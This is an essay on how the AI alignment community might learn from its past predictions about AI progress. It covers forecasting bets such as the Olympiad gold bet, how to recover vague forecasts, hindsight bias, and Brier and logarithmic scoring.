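# Can the Alignment Community Learn from Its Past Predictions about AI?

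## What it takes to learn from predictions

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems do what people want and to keep them from doing serious harm. The alignment community consists of the researchers, forum writers and forecasting groups who work on that problem or worry about it. For more than two decades, its members have predicted how fast AI would improve, how capable systems would behave and how likely they were to cause a catastrophe. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions. Learning from them is harder than looking up who was right, as a forecast about a school mathematics contest shows.

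In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. The participants included domain experts and superforecasters, who are people picked for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

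Someone who makes forty-three forecasts of 2.3% on unrelated matters should expect about one of the events to happen, so this result alone can't show whether the forecasters were unlucky or had a mistaken picture of AI. It does favour the experts, who gave the event almost four times the probability, though they also thought it very unlikely. If the forecasters' picture was mistaken, they may have misjudged how quickly language models would improve, or they may have had that about right and overrated how hard Olympiad problems are for a machine. These mistakes call for different corrections, and either could have led to a forecast of 2.3%.

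### From a claim to a changed belief

Learning from a prediction takes five steps, each of which can fail on its own. People must make a claim, establish whether it came true, score it, trace any error to a belief, and change that belief.

Public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025). A 2022 forum post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compares the worst cases of vague prediction to a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing and takes credit whenever the market falls. It recommends publishing forecasts in advance, wording them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attaching numbers, and making enough forecasts to rule out a fluke. A probability forecast, which gives an event a numerical chance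 of happening by a stated date, meets much of this standard.

The alignment community did make a forecast about nearly the same event as the tournament's. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had been arguing about how AI progress would go. In late 2021 they each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded his as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

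Resolving a forecast means establishing whether the event happened, which is not always simple. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad started from a challenge that required developers to release their system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle, so he restated the prediction as one about technical capability. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces OpenAI's report that its model had sat two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods". A prediction market on the bet eventually paid out on "yes", with Christiano's agreement.

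Fine print can change the answer to a forecasting question as well as delay it. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel on AI, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, read the prize rules. He explains in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Nothing published after 2025 could meet the 2027 deadline, so Mayland lowered his forecast for that date to 2%.

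In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day. Because the two-year rule still applies, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", and people who gave it a high probability because they expected AI to become this good at mathematics will score worse than people who read the rules. Mayland's 2% was a good forecast of the question as written, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about Mayland's view of AI. Mayland was bullish, and gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

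Scoring forecasts is also difficult, partly because they can be good or bad in more than one way. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose three people forecast whether AI will pass each of ten tests by the end of the year, and it passes five.

| Forecaster | On the five tests AI passed | On the five tests AI failed |
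|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% on each | 50% on each |
| Tom | 80% on four, 20% on one | 20% on four, 80% on one |
| Ruth | 30% on each | 10% on each |

Ines is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events at 50% happened, but has no discrimination. Tom has both qualities: four of the five events at 80% happened, and one of the five at 20%. Ruth discriminates perfectly, with every passed test ranked above every failed one, but is badly calibrated, because everything at 30% came true. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.25 for both Ines and Ruth, but they have different things to learn. Ruth understands which tests are hard and should raise all the numbers. Raising or lowering every number wouldn't help Ines tell which test would be passed next.

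It can also be unclear which forecast to score. Days before the Riemann proof, the central estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the problem would be resolved in 2035. As recently as July, the estimate had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that it is slightly unfair to treat these as current predictions, because many users never update their numbers. The site's active users probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but still well after 2026.

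People argue most about which belief caused an error. After the Riemann proof, some commentators suggested that the problem had been easier than everyone thought. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, regards this as mostly a way of avoiding the conclusion. He quotes a reply by Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, then finding much more efficient AI algorithms may be easier than expected too. Both sides agree on the outcome and the error, but they disagree about which belief produced the error, and the prediction's score can't settle that.

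It helps to write down beforehand what a result would imply for broader questions. Christiano did so in unusual detail. An Olympiad gold might raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. It would provide little evidence about whether extrapolating trends is a sound method, because this area had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published shortly before the 2025 contest, similarly tried to separate informative results from those that would merely generate hype. Even so, people forget the reasons behind a disagreement. When the news arrived, one reader of Christiano's old post admitted to having lost track of which models of the world had generated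 it.

The last step is to change the belief by the right amount. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so by Bayes' rule an observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice the weight after it happened. (Without a gold medal, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about a tenth, 0.92 divided by 0.84.) A commenter thought a doubling was far too strong for a question on which neither man had spent much effort, and proposed an update nearer 5%. Christiano largely agreed. People can also change their beliefs too much. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders raised the chance of someone settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, from 5% to over 50% for the period before 2028. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier 5% was too low.

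To find out whether people's beliefs have changed, researchers have to ask the same people again. Few groups do this, but the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026, when it asked its panel a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that it had first asked in the summer of 2025 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

### Four kinds of claim

Psychologists largely agree on when people learn from experience. People need immediate, accurate feedback, and the task has to be predictable, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) identifies the same two requirements, although Kahneman is known for work on the failures of expert intuition and Klein for work on its successes. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) adds that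 the information people learn from should closely match the situation in which they will apply it. It calls an environment "kind" when the two match closely and "wicked" when they don't. For predictions about AI, the environment ranges from moderately kind to extremely wicked, depending on what is being predicted.

The best predictions to learn from are those about what AI will be able to do by a given date. One example is a prediction that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another is a forecast of an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. These predictions resolve within months or a few years, and most people accept the result, apart from disputes over exact wording. However, they only partly match the questions forecasters later want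 to answer. For example, someone who has learned how fast AI improves at contest mathematics may want to apply that lesson to biology.

Claims about how AI systems will behave are harder to check, because they usually depend on a condition rather than a date. In the late 2010s, alignment researchers often illustrated their problem with a household robot that smashes a vase while cleaning because its objective didn't mention vases. Suppose a robot now cleans the house without breaking the vase. Some people would count that against the researchers. Others would reply that the vase only illustrated a difficulty expected in systems far more capable than people, so the prediction hasn't been tested yet. We can't decide between them unless someone wrote down the level of capability at which the trouble should start.

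Claims about society's response cover matters such as adoption, spending and regulation. For example, the median LEAP expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Official statistics or company data can resolve many of these claims, but the outcomes depend on both what AI can do and what people let it do. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year and forecast 2.2% for 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3%. Mayland's theory was that capability builds up first and is then deployed slowly, city by city and regulation by regulation. If the true figure is 3%, the experts will have overestimated the share of trips, but they may well have been right about how well the cars drive.

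Predictions of catastrophe give almost no usable feedback. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the forecast. A year without catastrophe is only weak evidence against the pessimists, because even they expected most years to be safe. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another gives 0.01%, a safe year shifts the odds between them by about 1% in favour of the optimist (0.9999 divided by 0.99), and ten safe years shift them by about 10%. If a pessimist thinks the danger begins only when AI passes some threshold, safe years before then are no evidence against that view.

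One way around this is to trust the people who do well on short-run questions to answer the long-run ones, but this didn't work in the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Another is to look for earlier events on which optimists and pessimists disagree. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried this, searching for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". The Riemann hypothesis is perhaps the closest thing to an agreed warning sign, since people had named it in advance as a mark of dangerously advanced AI. But its proof resolves a claim about capability, and the two sides still dispute the argument that leads from capability to catastrophe.

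### Whose forecasts have scores

Most of the scored forecasts about AI don't come from the alignment community. Some come from machine-learning researchers, many of whom have never worked on safety. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of such researchers, pointed out that many of its milestones were expected within a decade and would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". Others come from superforecasters, who earned that title mainly by forecasting geopolitical events. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that tournament questions are much tidier than real-world problems. The rest come largely from mixed panels such as LEAP, whose 339 experts span industry, academia and policy. These groups include some alignment researchers, but a median over the whole panel doesn't show their forecasts separately.

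The community's own predictions can be found in scattered bets, like the one on the Olympiad, and in collections assembled by hand. The best known of these collections is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical look at Yudkowsky's past predictions. Garfinkel later explained that the examples came out of reading old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, which had left the impression that Yudkowsky's record, and to some extent that of the surrounding community, was worse than Garfinkel had realised. Garfinkel conceded that the original post didn't describe this process, though readers needed to know it to judge how representative the examples were.

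Because the record is so thin, it is easy to credit or blame the wrong people. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast is not evidence against alignment researchers, two of whom gave nearly the same event probabilities of 8% and at least 16%. But those two forecasts, both from prominent men, don't show how well the rest of the field predicted.

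## Recovering what was predicted

Alignment researchers have made most of their predictions in passing, in blog posts, interviews, comment threads and papers about something else. To score one, somebody has to find it and work out what event it predicts, by what date, and how likely its author thought the event was. That person usually knows what happened, and each of these decisions can raise or lower the score. Researchers who study intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for longer, and their methods apply fairly well here.

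### Coding old forecasts

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had about a thirty percent chance of succeeding, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that it had "a fair chance of success". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable.

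Forty-five years later Stratfor, a company that sells political forecasts, wrote that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of joining the country's Assembly of Experts. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, turned phrases like that into numbers. They followed a written protocol to extract every unconditional prediction from fourteen documents, keeping the original wording even where it would clearly cause problems, and ended up with 237 events. Several readers independently wrote down the probability that the document seemed to give each event, and the researchers averaged the answers. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, looked up whether each event had happened. The team then measured accuracy in the same way as for numerical forecasts.

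The readers agreed fairly well. Among the three who read everything, the correlation was 0.70, though one gave 71% on average and another 62%. When two of the people checking outcomes both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Errors in checking outcomes can make a good forecaster look bad. If 75% of a set of predicted events happened and the checkers get nine cases in ten right, they'll record that 70% happened, and a forecaster who said 75% will look overconfident.

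The team couldn't establish a usable outcome for fifty of the 237 events. For example, a 2007 US intelligence estimate implied that Turkey would get rid of a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, or perhaps only that it wanted to. Three readers gave this 70%, 50% and 30%, one checker said it had happened and another said it hadn't, and the team dropped the event.

Readers also have their own opinions, so for the most recent documents Lehner and colleagues asked them for a personal probability as well as the one they read in the text. This is a sensible precaution, because a reader who knows the subject may correct a bad forecast without saying so. In a later study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, readers sometimes moved their own probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, and they tended to be right when they did.

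Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had an easier job because analysts in one division of the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit had already put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts, though they left the numbers out of the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes collected every judgment that fifteen analysts had made over about six years, counting repeated judgments once. Well over half were dropped before scoring.

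| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by one analyst, with complete records | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes. To check their consistency, both coded the same fifty forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them. The mean Brier score was 0.074, where someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Mandel and Barnes then put discarded forecasts back in to test whether excluding them had made the analysts look more accurate. The score rose to 0.090 with the ambiguous outcomes included at part value, and to 0.097 with the vaguely worded forecasts included and treated as 50%. Both scores are still very good, so the exclusions don't explain the result. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill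 in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers collected 3,622 forecasts and could translate the wording of 2,013 into numbers.

Mandel and Barnes set aside the 15% of judgments that were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely") and the 25% that explained something instead of predicting it. The same rule would exclude much more of alignment writing, because arguments about AI risk consist largely of conditionals and explanations. A coder who applied it would recover the field's predicted dates and its guesses about benchmarks, but very little of its account of why advanced AI would be dangerous.

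### Which statements get collected

Collections of AI predictions rarely follow a written rule. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiles one every year on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as jessicata, and grades the predictions that have come due. In the edition that looks back on 2025, she graded one prediction correct, one partly correct, and nine wrong. Eight of the wrong predictions overestimated AI, and the other, which was Taylor's, underestimated it.

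The list is weak evidence that people overestimate AI. Taylor calls it a "convenience sample" and points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive. Someone who expected an uneventful 2025 had little reason to post about it. The list also mixes company heads, anonymous accounts and well-known critics of AI such as Gary Marcus, who made the one correct prediction, so it shows little about alignment researchers in particular.

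Under a fixed rule, the collector would choose the authors before looking at what they said, then take every dated claim from a stated set of places over a stated period. One reader of Taylor's list proposed something similar, which was to scrape the predictions of about a hundred prominent AI commentators and have a language model put them in a standard form for checking. That would stop the collector from picking favourites, but the authors would still have chosen what to write about. Lehner and colleagues found that forecasters mostly describe events they think likely and skip the obvious ones. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes a hundred forecasts and publishes only the ten near 75%, the average error on those ten will be about 0.37, which looks poor. This kind of selection affects calibration much less than it affects other measures.

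Careful collectors also misread predictions. Taylor first recorded the research organisation Forethought as predicting a century of technological progress by 2035. A reader pointed out that Forethought expected this progress within a decade of transformative AI arriving, whenever that might be, and Taylor replaced the entry. Taylor also quoted a forum user's prediction about models that keep learning as they run. The user replied that the original post had listed specific developments and given them a probability of about 75%, both of which Taylor had left out. Readers can misinterpret dates too, for example by taking the year in the title of the scenario *AI 2027* as its median forecast. People who were still around to object caught the mistakes in Taylor's list, but there may be nobody left to correct a misreading of a mailing-list post from 2005.

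### What the words meant

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Taylor graded this "false in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric. A reader objected that lines are a natural measure of the amount of code, and were probably what Amodei meant.

They considered several readings. Amodei could have meant all code written anywhere, but Taylor didn't want to use that measure, since anyone can write a script that produces endless lines. Taylor preferred code actually merged at large technology companies, and expected that AI's share there was below 90% at the time. The reader thought the context, a discussion of jobs, suggested he meant economically useful code. Another reader linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at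 Anthropic. Companies doing routine work could plausibly have had a higher share than Anthropic, though, because AI handles boilerplate well.

Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the claim was true on any reading, and even the reader who defended counting lines thought Amodei was probably wrong. So "false" is a fair grade, but the lesson to draw from it depends on how the code is measured. If AI was writing 80% of merged lines in September 2025, Amodei was slightly early, but if it was writing 30% of the economically important code, he had misunderstood either the models or what programmers do. Amodei also gave no probability, so anyone recording the prediction would have to guess how sure he was. Lehner's approach would be to give several readers the full transcript, ask each for an event and a probability, and publish the spread of their answers.

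### Whether the event happened

Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years, made much more explicit predictions. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one by the end of the year. She scored all ten predictions on August 13 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

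| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
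| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra describes a task as "falsified" once an AI has done it. A coder who read the word literally would mark her wrong about Pokémon and the Olympiad problem, even though she had given AI an 80% chance of doing each.

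The two models gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that the task probably hadn't been done. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer, but she also thought an agent might manage the whole party if somebody spent more on setting it up than a child's party is worth. She marked the item as unclear. Her forecast was about AI "doing" the task, and it's hard to say whether that covers a task that AI could do but nobody has bothered to have it do.

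The mathematics paper was even harder to judge. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified. Cotra at first assumed that this met her prediction. But the prediction had said "write a paper", and several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to do that themselves. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considers the task achieved in spirit, but she accepts that agents might not write the paper themselves by the end of the year.

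The score depends heavily on these judgments. If the year had ended that day, a strict judge would have counted only the Pokémon game and the Olympiad problem as done and given Cotra a Brier score of 0.22, barely better than saying 50% to everything. A lenient judge would have also counted the visual novel, the party and the paper. Her score would then have been 0.16 and her calibration perfect, with AI having done four of the five tasks she gave an 80% chance and one of the five she gave 20%. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The lenient count fits that conclusion better, since it reaches the five tasks she expected for the whole year with more than four months left.

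Writing clear questions also has a drawback. Cotra notes that she picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI than most work. In August she discussed one of her broader forecasts in terms of "parity", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human technical staff than its AI agents. Her January forecast was for a slightly different point, when losing all the humans would slow the company by no more than 25%. She notes the switch in a footnote and expects the two points to arrive at about the same time.

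### Hindsight bias

Cotra could check her August wording against her January post. People who rely on memory tend to recall their predictions as closer to what happened than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this on real forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

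Outcomes also affect people who never made a forecast. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes giving students a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about how it ended. Four other groups each learned a different "true" outcome, three of which were false. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the account. Students who knew nothing of the ending gave a British victory 34%, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the figures were 21% and 38%. Across several stories and 24 such comparisons, the reported outcome always got the higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. (LessWrong's own primer, *Hindsight bias*, credits this experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth.)

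In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still overestimated what they would have known. The students in the first experiment had also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers learned caution after serious setbacks than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won. The same thing can easily happen with AI. Now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, the early signs of its mathematical ability are easy to pick out, and it takes some effort to remember why sensible people doubted them. Courts have a similar problem. *Hindsight bias* (2012) points out that the law in many countries requires judging defendants by what they could reasonably have known at the time, but that people's judgments routinely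 shift once they know an accident happened.

The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means that about 65% of people who know the outcome will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, which is an effect of about the same size. It also found that familiarity with the task changes the effect. Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two later failures. These results don't justify assuming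 that every recollection is badly distorted, but a shift of ten points would turn a forecast of 45% into a memory of 55%, and "probably not" into "probably".

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't work well against hindsight bias. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. One or two alternatives seem to be enough. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues later found that asking for ten can make the bias worse, apparently because people struggle to think of so many and conclude that the outcome was inevitable.

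Ideally, coders wouldn't know the outcomes, but few people can follow technical writing about alignment without also knowing what AI has done since. Lehner and colleagues also worried about hindsight, since their readers coded eleven of the fourteen documents years after the events. They compared these with the three documents coded before the events and found no sign that hindsight had inflated the accuracy of the eleven. This test is weak because one of the three, on Sudan, contained fourteen events that readers took to be very unlikely and that didn't happen, which by itself makes the forecasts coded in advance look accurate. Their other precaution, which is easier to copy, was to have one group of people read the forecasts and another look up the outcomes.

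### Defences after a miss

Even with the original words on the table, a forecaster can explain a miss away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts on world politics as their predictions came true or failed, and describes the results in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Those who had been wrong drew on a fairly standard set of defences:

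- The conditions for the prediction were never met.
- Something unforeseeable from outside interfered.
- It almost happened.
- It hasn't happened yet, and only the timing was off.
- Politics is too chaotic for anyone to predict.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Experts whose predictions had failed found these defences more convincing than experts whose predictions had succeeded did, and the defences helped them keep their confidence in the theories behind the predictions. But any of the defences can be true. For instance, people who warn about AI have a reasonable claim to the sixth if they said beforehand that they would rather warn too early than too late.

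People constantly use the timing defence in AI, and one entry in Taylor's collection is a good test of it. In 2024 Aidan McLau posted that one of OpenAI's o-series models would likely "(p=.6)" solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It is the only one of the eleven graded predictions with a numerical probability. No model solved one that year, but OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, and Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. McLau could fairly say that AI did what the forecast described, less than a year late.

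The forecast failed as worded. Its Brier score is 0.36, while a sceptic who had said 5% would score 0.0025. Whether the later proofs compensate for this failure depends on what McLau expected for 2026. Suppose that, after a year without a solution, McLau would again have said 60% and the sceptic 5%, counting a solution by any AI system. McLau would then have given a probability of 24% (0.4 × 0.6) to a miss in 2025 followed by a solution in 2026, and the sceptic just under 5% (0.95 × 0.05). Over the two years together, the evidence favours McLau by five to one. McLau would be slightly ahead even with a forecast of 12% for 2026.

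But the post gave no number for 2026. McLau might have expected steady progress, or might have thought that the o-series would either solve a problem quickly or stall, and nobody can credit McLau with whichever view turned out better. The timing defence is legitimate when the forecaster wrote down probabilities for later dates, or at least gave a reason for the prediction that made a slightly later date likely too. The forecaster also has to count the original date as a miss. And if the date was the whole point, as in a warning that a government has two years to prepare, being right eventually isn't much help.

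The defence becomes less convincing each time it is used. According to Taylor's collection, Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure".

People can also concede too early. In 2018 and 2019, one prominent alignment researcher worried that training AI by trial and error on long tasks would become very important and would make alignment harder. A few years later, when language models seemed to need little of this training, the researcher acknowledged being wrong. Developers then began using much more trial-and-error training to build reasoning models, and one of the field's critics suggested that the original worry had been close to right.

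### Published and private views

That critic also complains more broadly that the community has forgotten its old assumptions. The critic joined the forum discussions in 2019 and remembers people holding fairly firm views about which problems would be hard. Those views seemed to imply predictions about AI long before it surpassed humans. When some of the problems turned out to be easier than expected (the main dispute is over getting AI to grasp what people want), many people said they had never considered them the hard part. The critic thinks this makes the field's track record look better than it is.

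Hindsight bias could produce this pattern without anyone being dishonest. It could also affect the critic, who is describing the mood in 2019 from memory.

Some researchers reply that their published work was never a good guide to what they believed. One says that by 2017 he expected training on human feedback to work fairly well for language models and chose research projects accordingly, but didn't say so clearly in public. Another warns against reading too much into papers written for machine-learning conferences, where authors often couldn't give their real reasons. This researcher had heard of a reviewer who wanted to reject a paper they found technically solid, because it was motivated by the safety of human-level AI and the reviewer didn't believe in human-level AI. A few people also disagreed in public at the time, which is easier to verify than what someone privately believed.

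This is plausible, but we can credit a private belief only if someone can produce a dated record of it. The researcher who had expected human feedback to work did have such a record, because in autumn 2018 he wrote down and shared forecasts that anyone can score in 2028. He gave a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks would produce transformative AI by then, and another 7.5% chance that it would produce models smart enough to be transformative but held up by engineering problems.

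Without such records, people arguing over what the field used to think have to reread old posts and debate what they meant. Intelligence agencies have often preferred to evaluate themselves in much the same way, by critical review. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, argue against relying on this method, because experts in other complex fields who assess themselves only by critical review often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

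It is best to score a published claim and a private belief as separate predictions, even when they come from the same person. Other researchers, funders and officials had only the published claim to rely on. If that claim was wrong and the private belief was right, the researcher may need to change little in their views about AI but a good deal in how they decide what to publish.

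## Scoring forecasts fairly

After recovering a forecast and settling whether the event happened, a reviewer still has to decide how good the forecast was. A fair score should reward forecasters for stating what they believe, without favouring those who pick easy questions. Simple formulas can reward honesty, but adjusting for easy questions takes more judgment. Some well-known track records in AI look less impressive after this adjustment.

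### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Write p for the probability a forecaster gave, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The two most common penalties are:

- Brier: (p − o)²
- Logarithmic: −ln p if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

The forecaster's score is the average penalty over all the questions, so lower is better.

Suppose a researcher believes that an AI system has a 70% chance of passing a test. The table gives the penalty the researcher should expect for reporting different probabilities. The last column uses a cruder rule, which takes the gap between p and o without squaring it.

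| Reported probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The researcher does best by reporting 70% under the Brier and logarithmic rules, but by claiming to be certain under the plain gap. For the Brier score, if the researcher believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The researcher can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when p equals q. This holds for people who care about their average score. In a contest with a single prize, exaggerating can still improve the chance of winning, because cautious forecasts rarely come first.

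The two rules differ most on small probabilities. Suppose one person gives a breakthrough a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The difference between two people's logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the same ratio Bayes' rule uses. The logarithmic penalties for Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% on an Olympiad gold medal therefore differ by ln 2, or about 0.69.

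The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a single wrong forecast of 0%, and people do make such forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median machine-learning researcher gave a 0% chance that machines would be able to replace AI researchers within ten years. The Brier score is more practical for records with answers like that, but it gives nearly the same score to someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.01%.

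### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes the forecaster's abilities with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, a grader sorts the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability and works out three quantities:

- Calibration error: the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened.
- Discrimination: the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all the questions together.
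- Base-rate uncertainty: b(1 − b), where b is the share for all the questions together.

Larger groups count for more in the first two averages. The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus base-rate uncertainty. For Ines, Tom and Ruth, who each forecast whether AI would pass ten tests, the results are:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
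|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (50% on everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tom (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Ruth (30% or 10%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ruth's perfect discrimination and terrible calibration cancel out exactly, which is why her score matches Ines's.

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does. In the second case, a forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance scores 0.09 without knowing anything about individual events. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore risky. The Canadian intelligence analysts, who scored 0.074, weren't necessarily better forecasters than AI researchers who scored 0.2, because the analysts may have had more questions with obvious answers.

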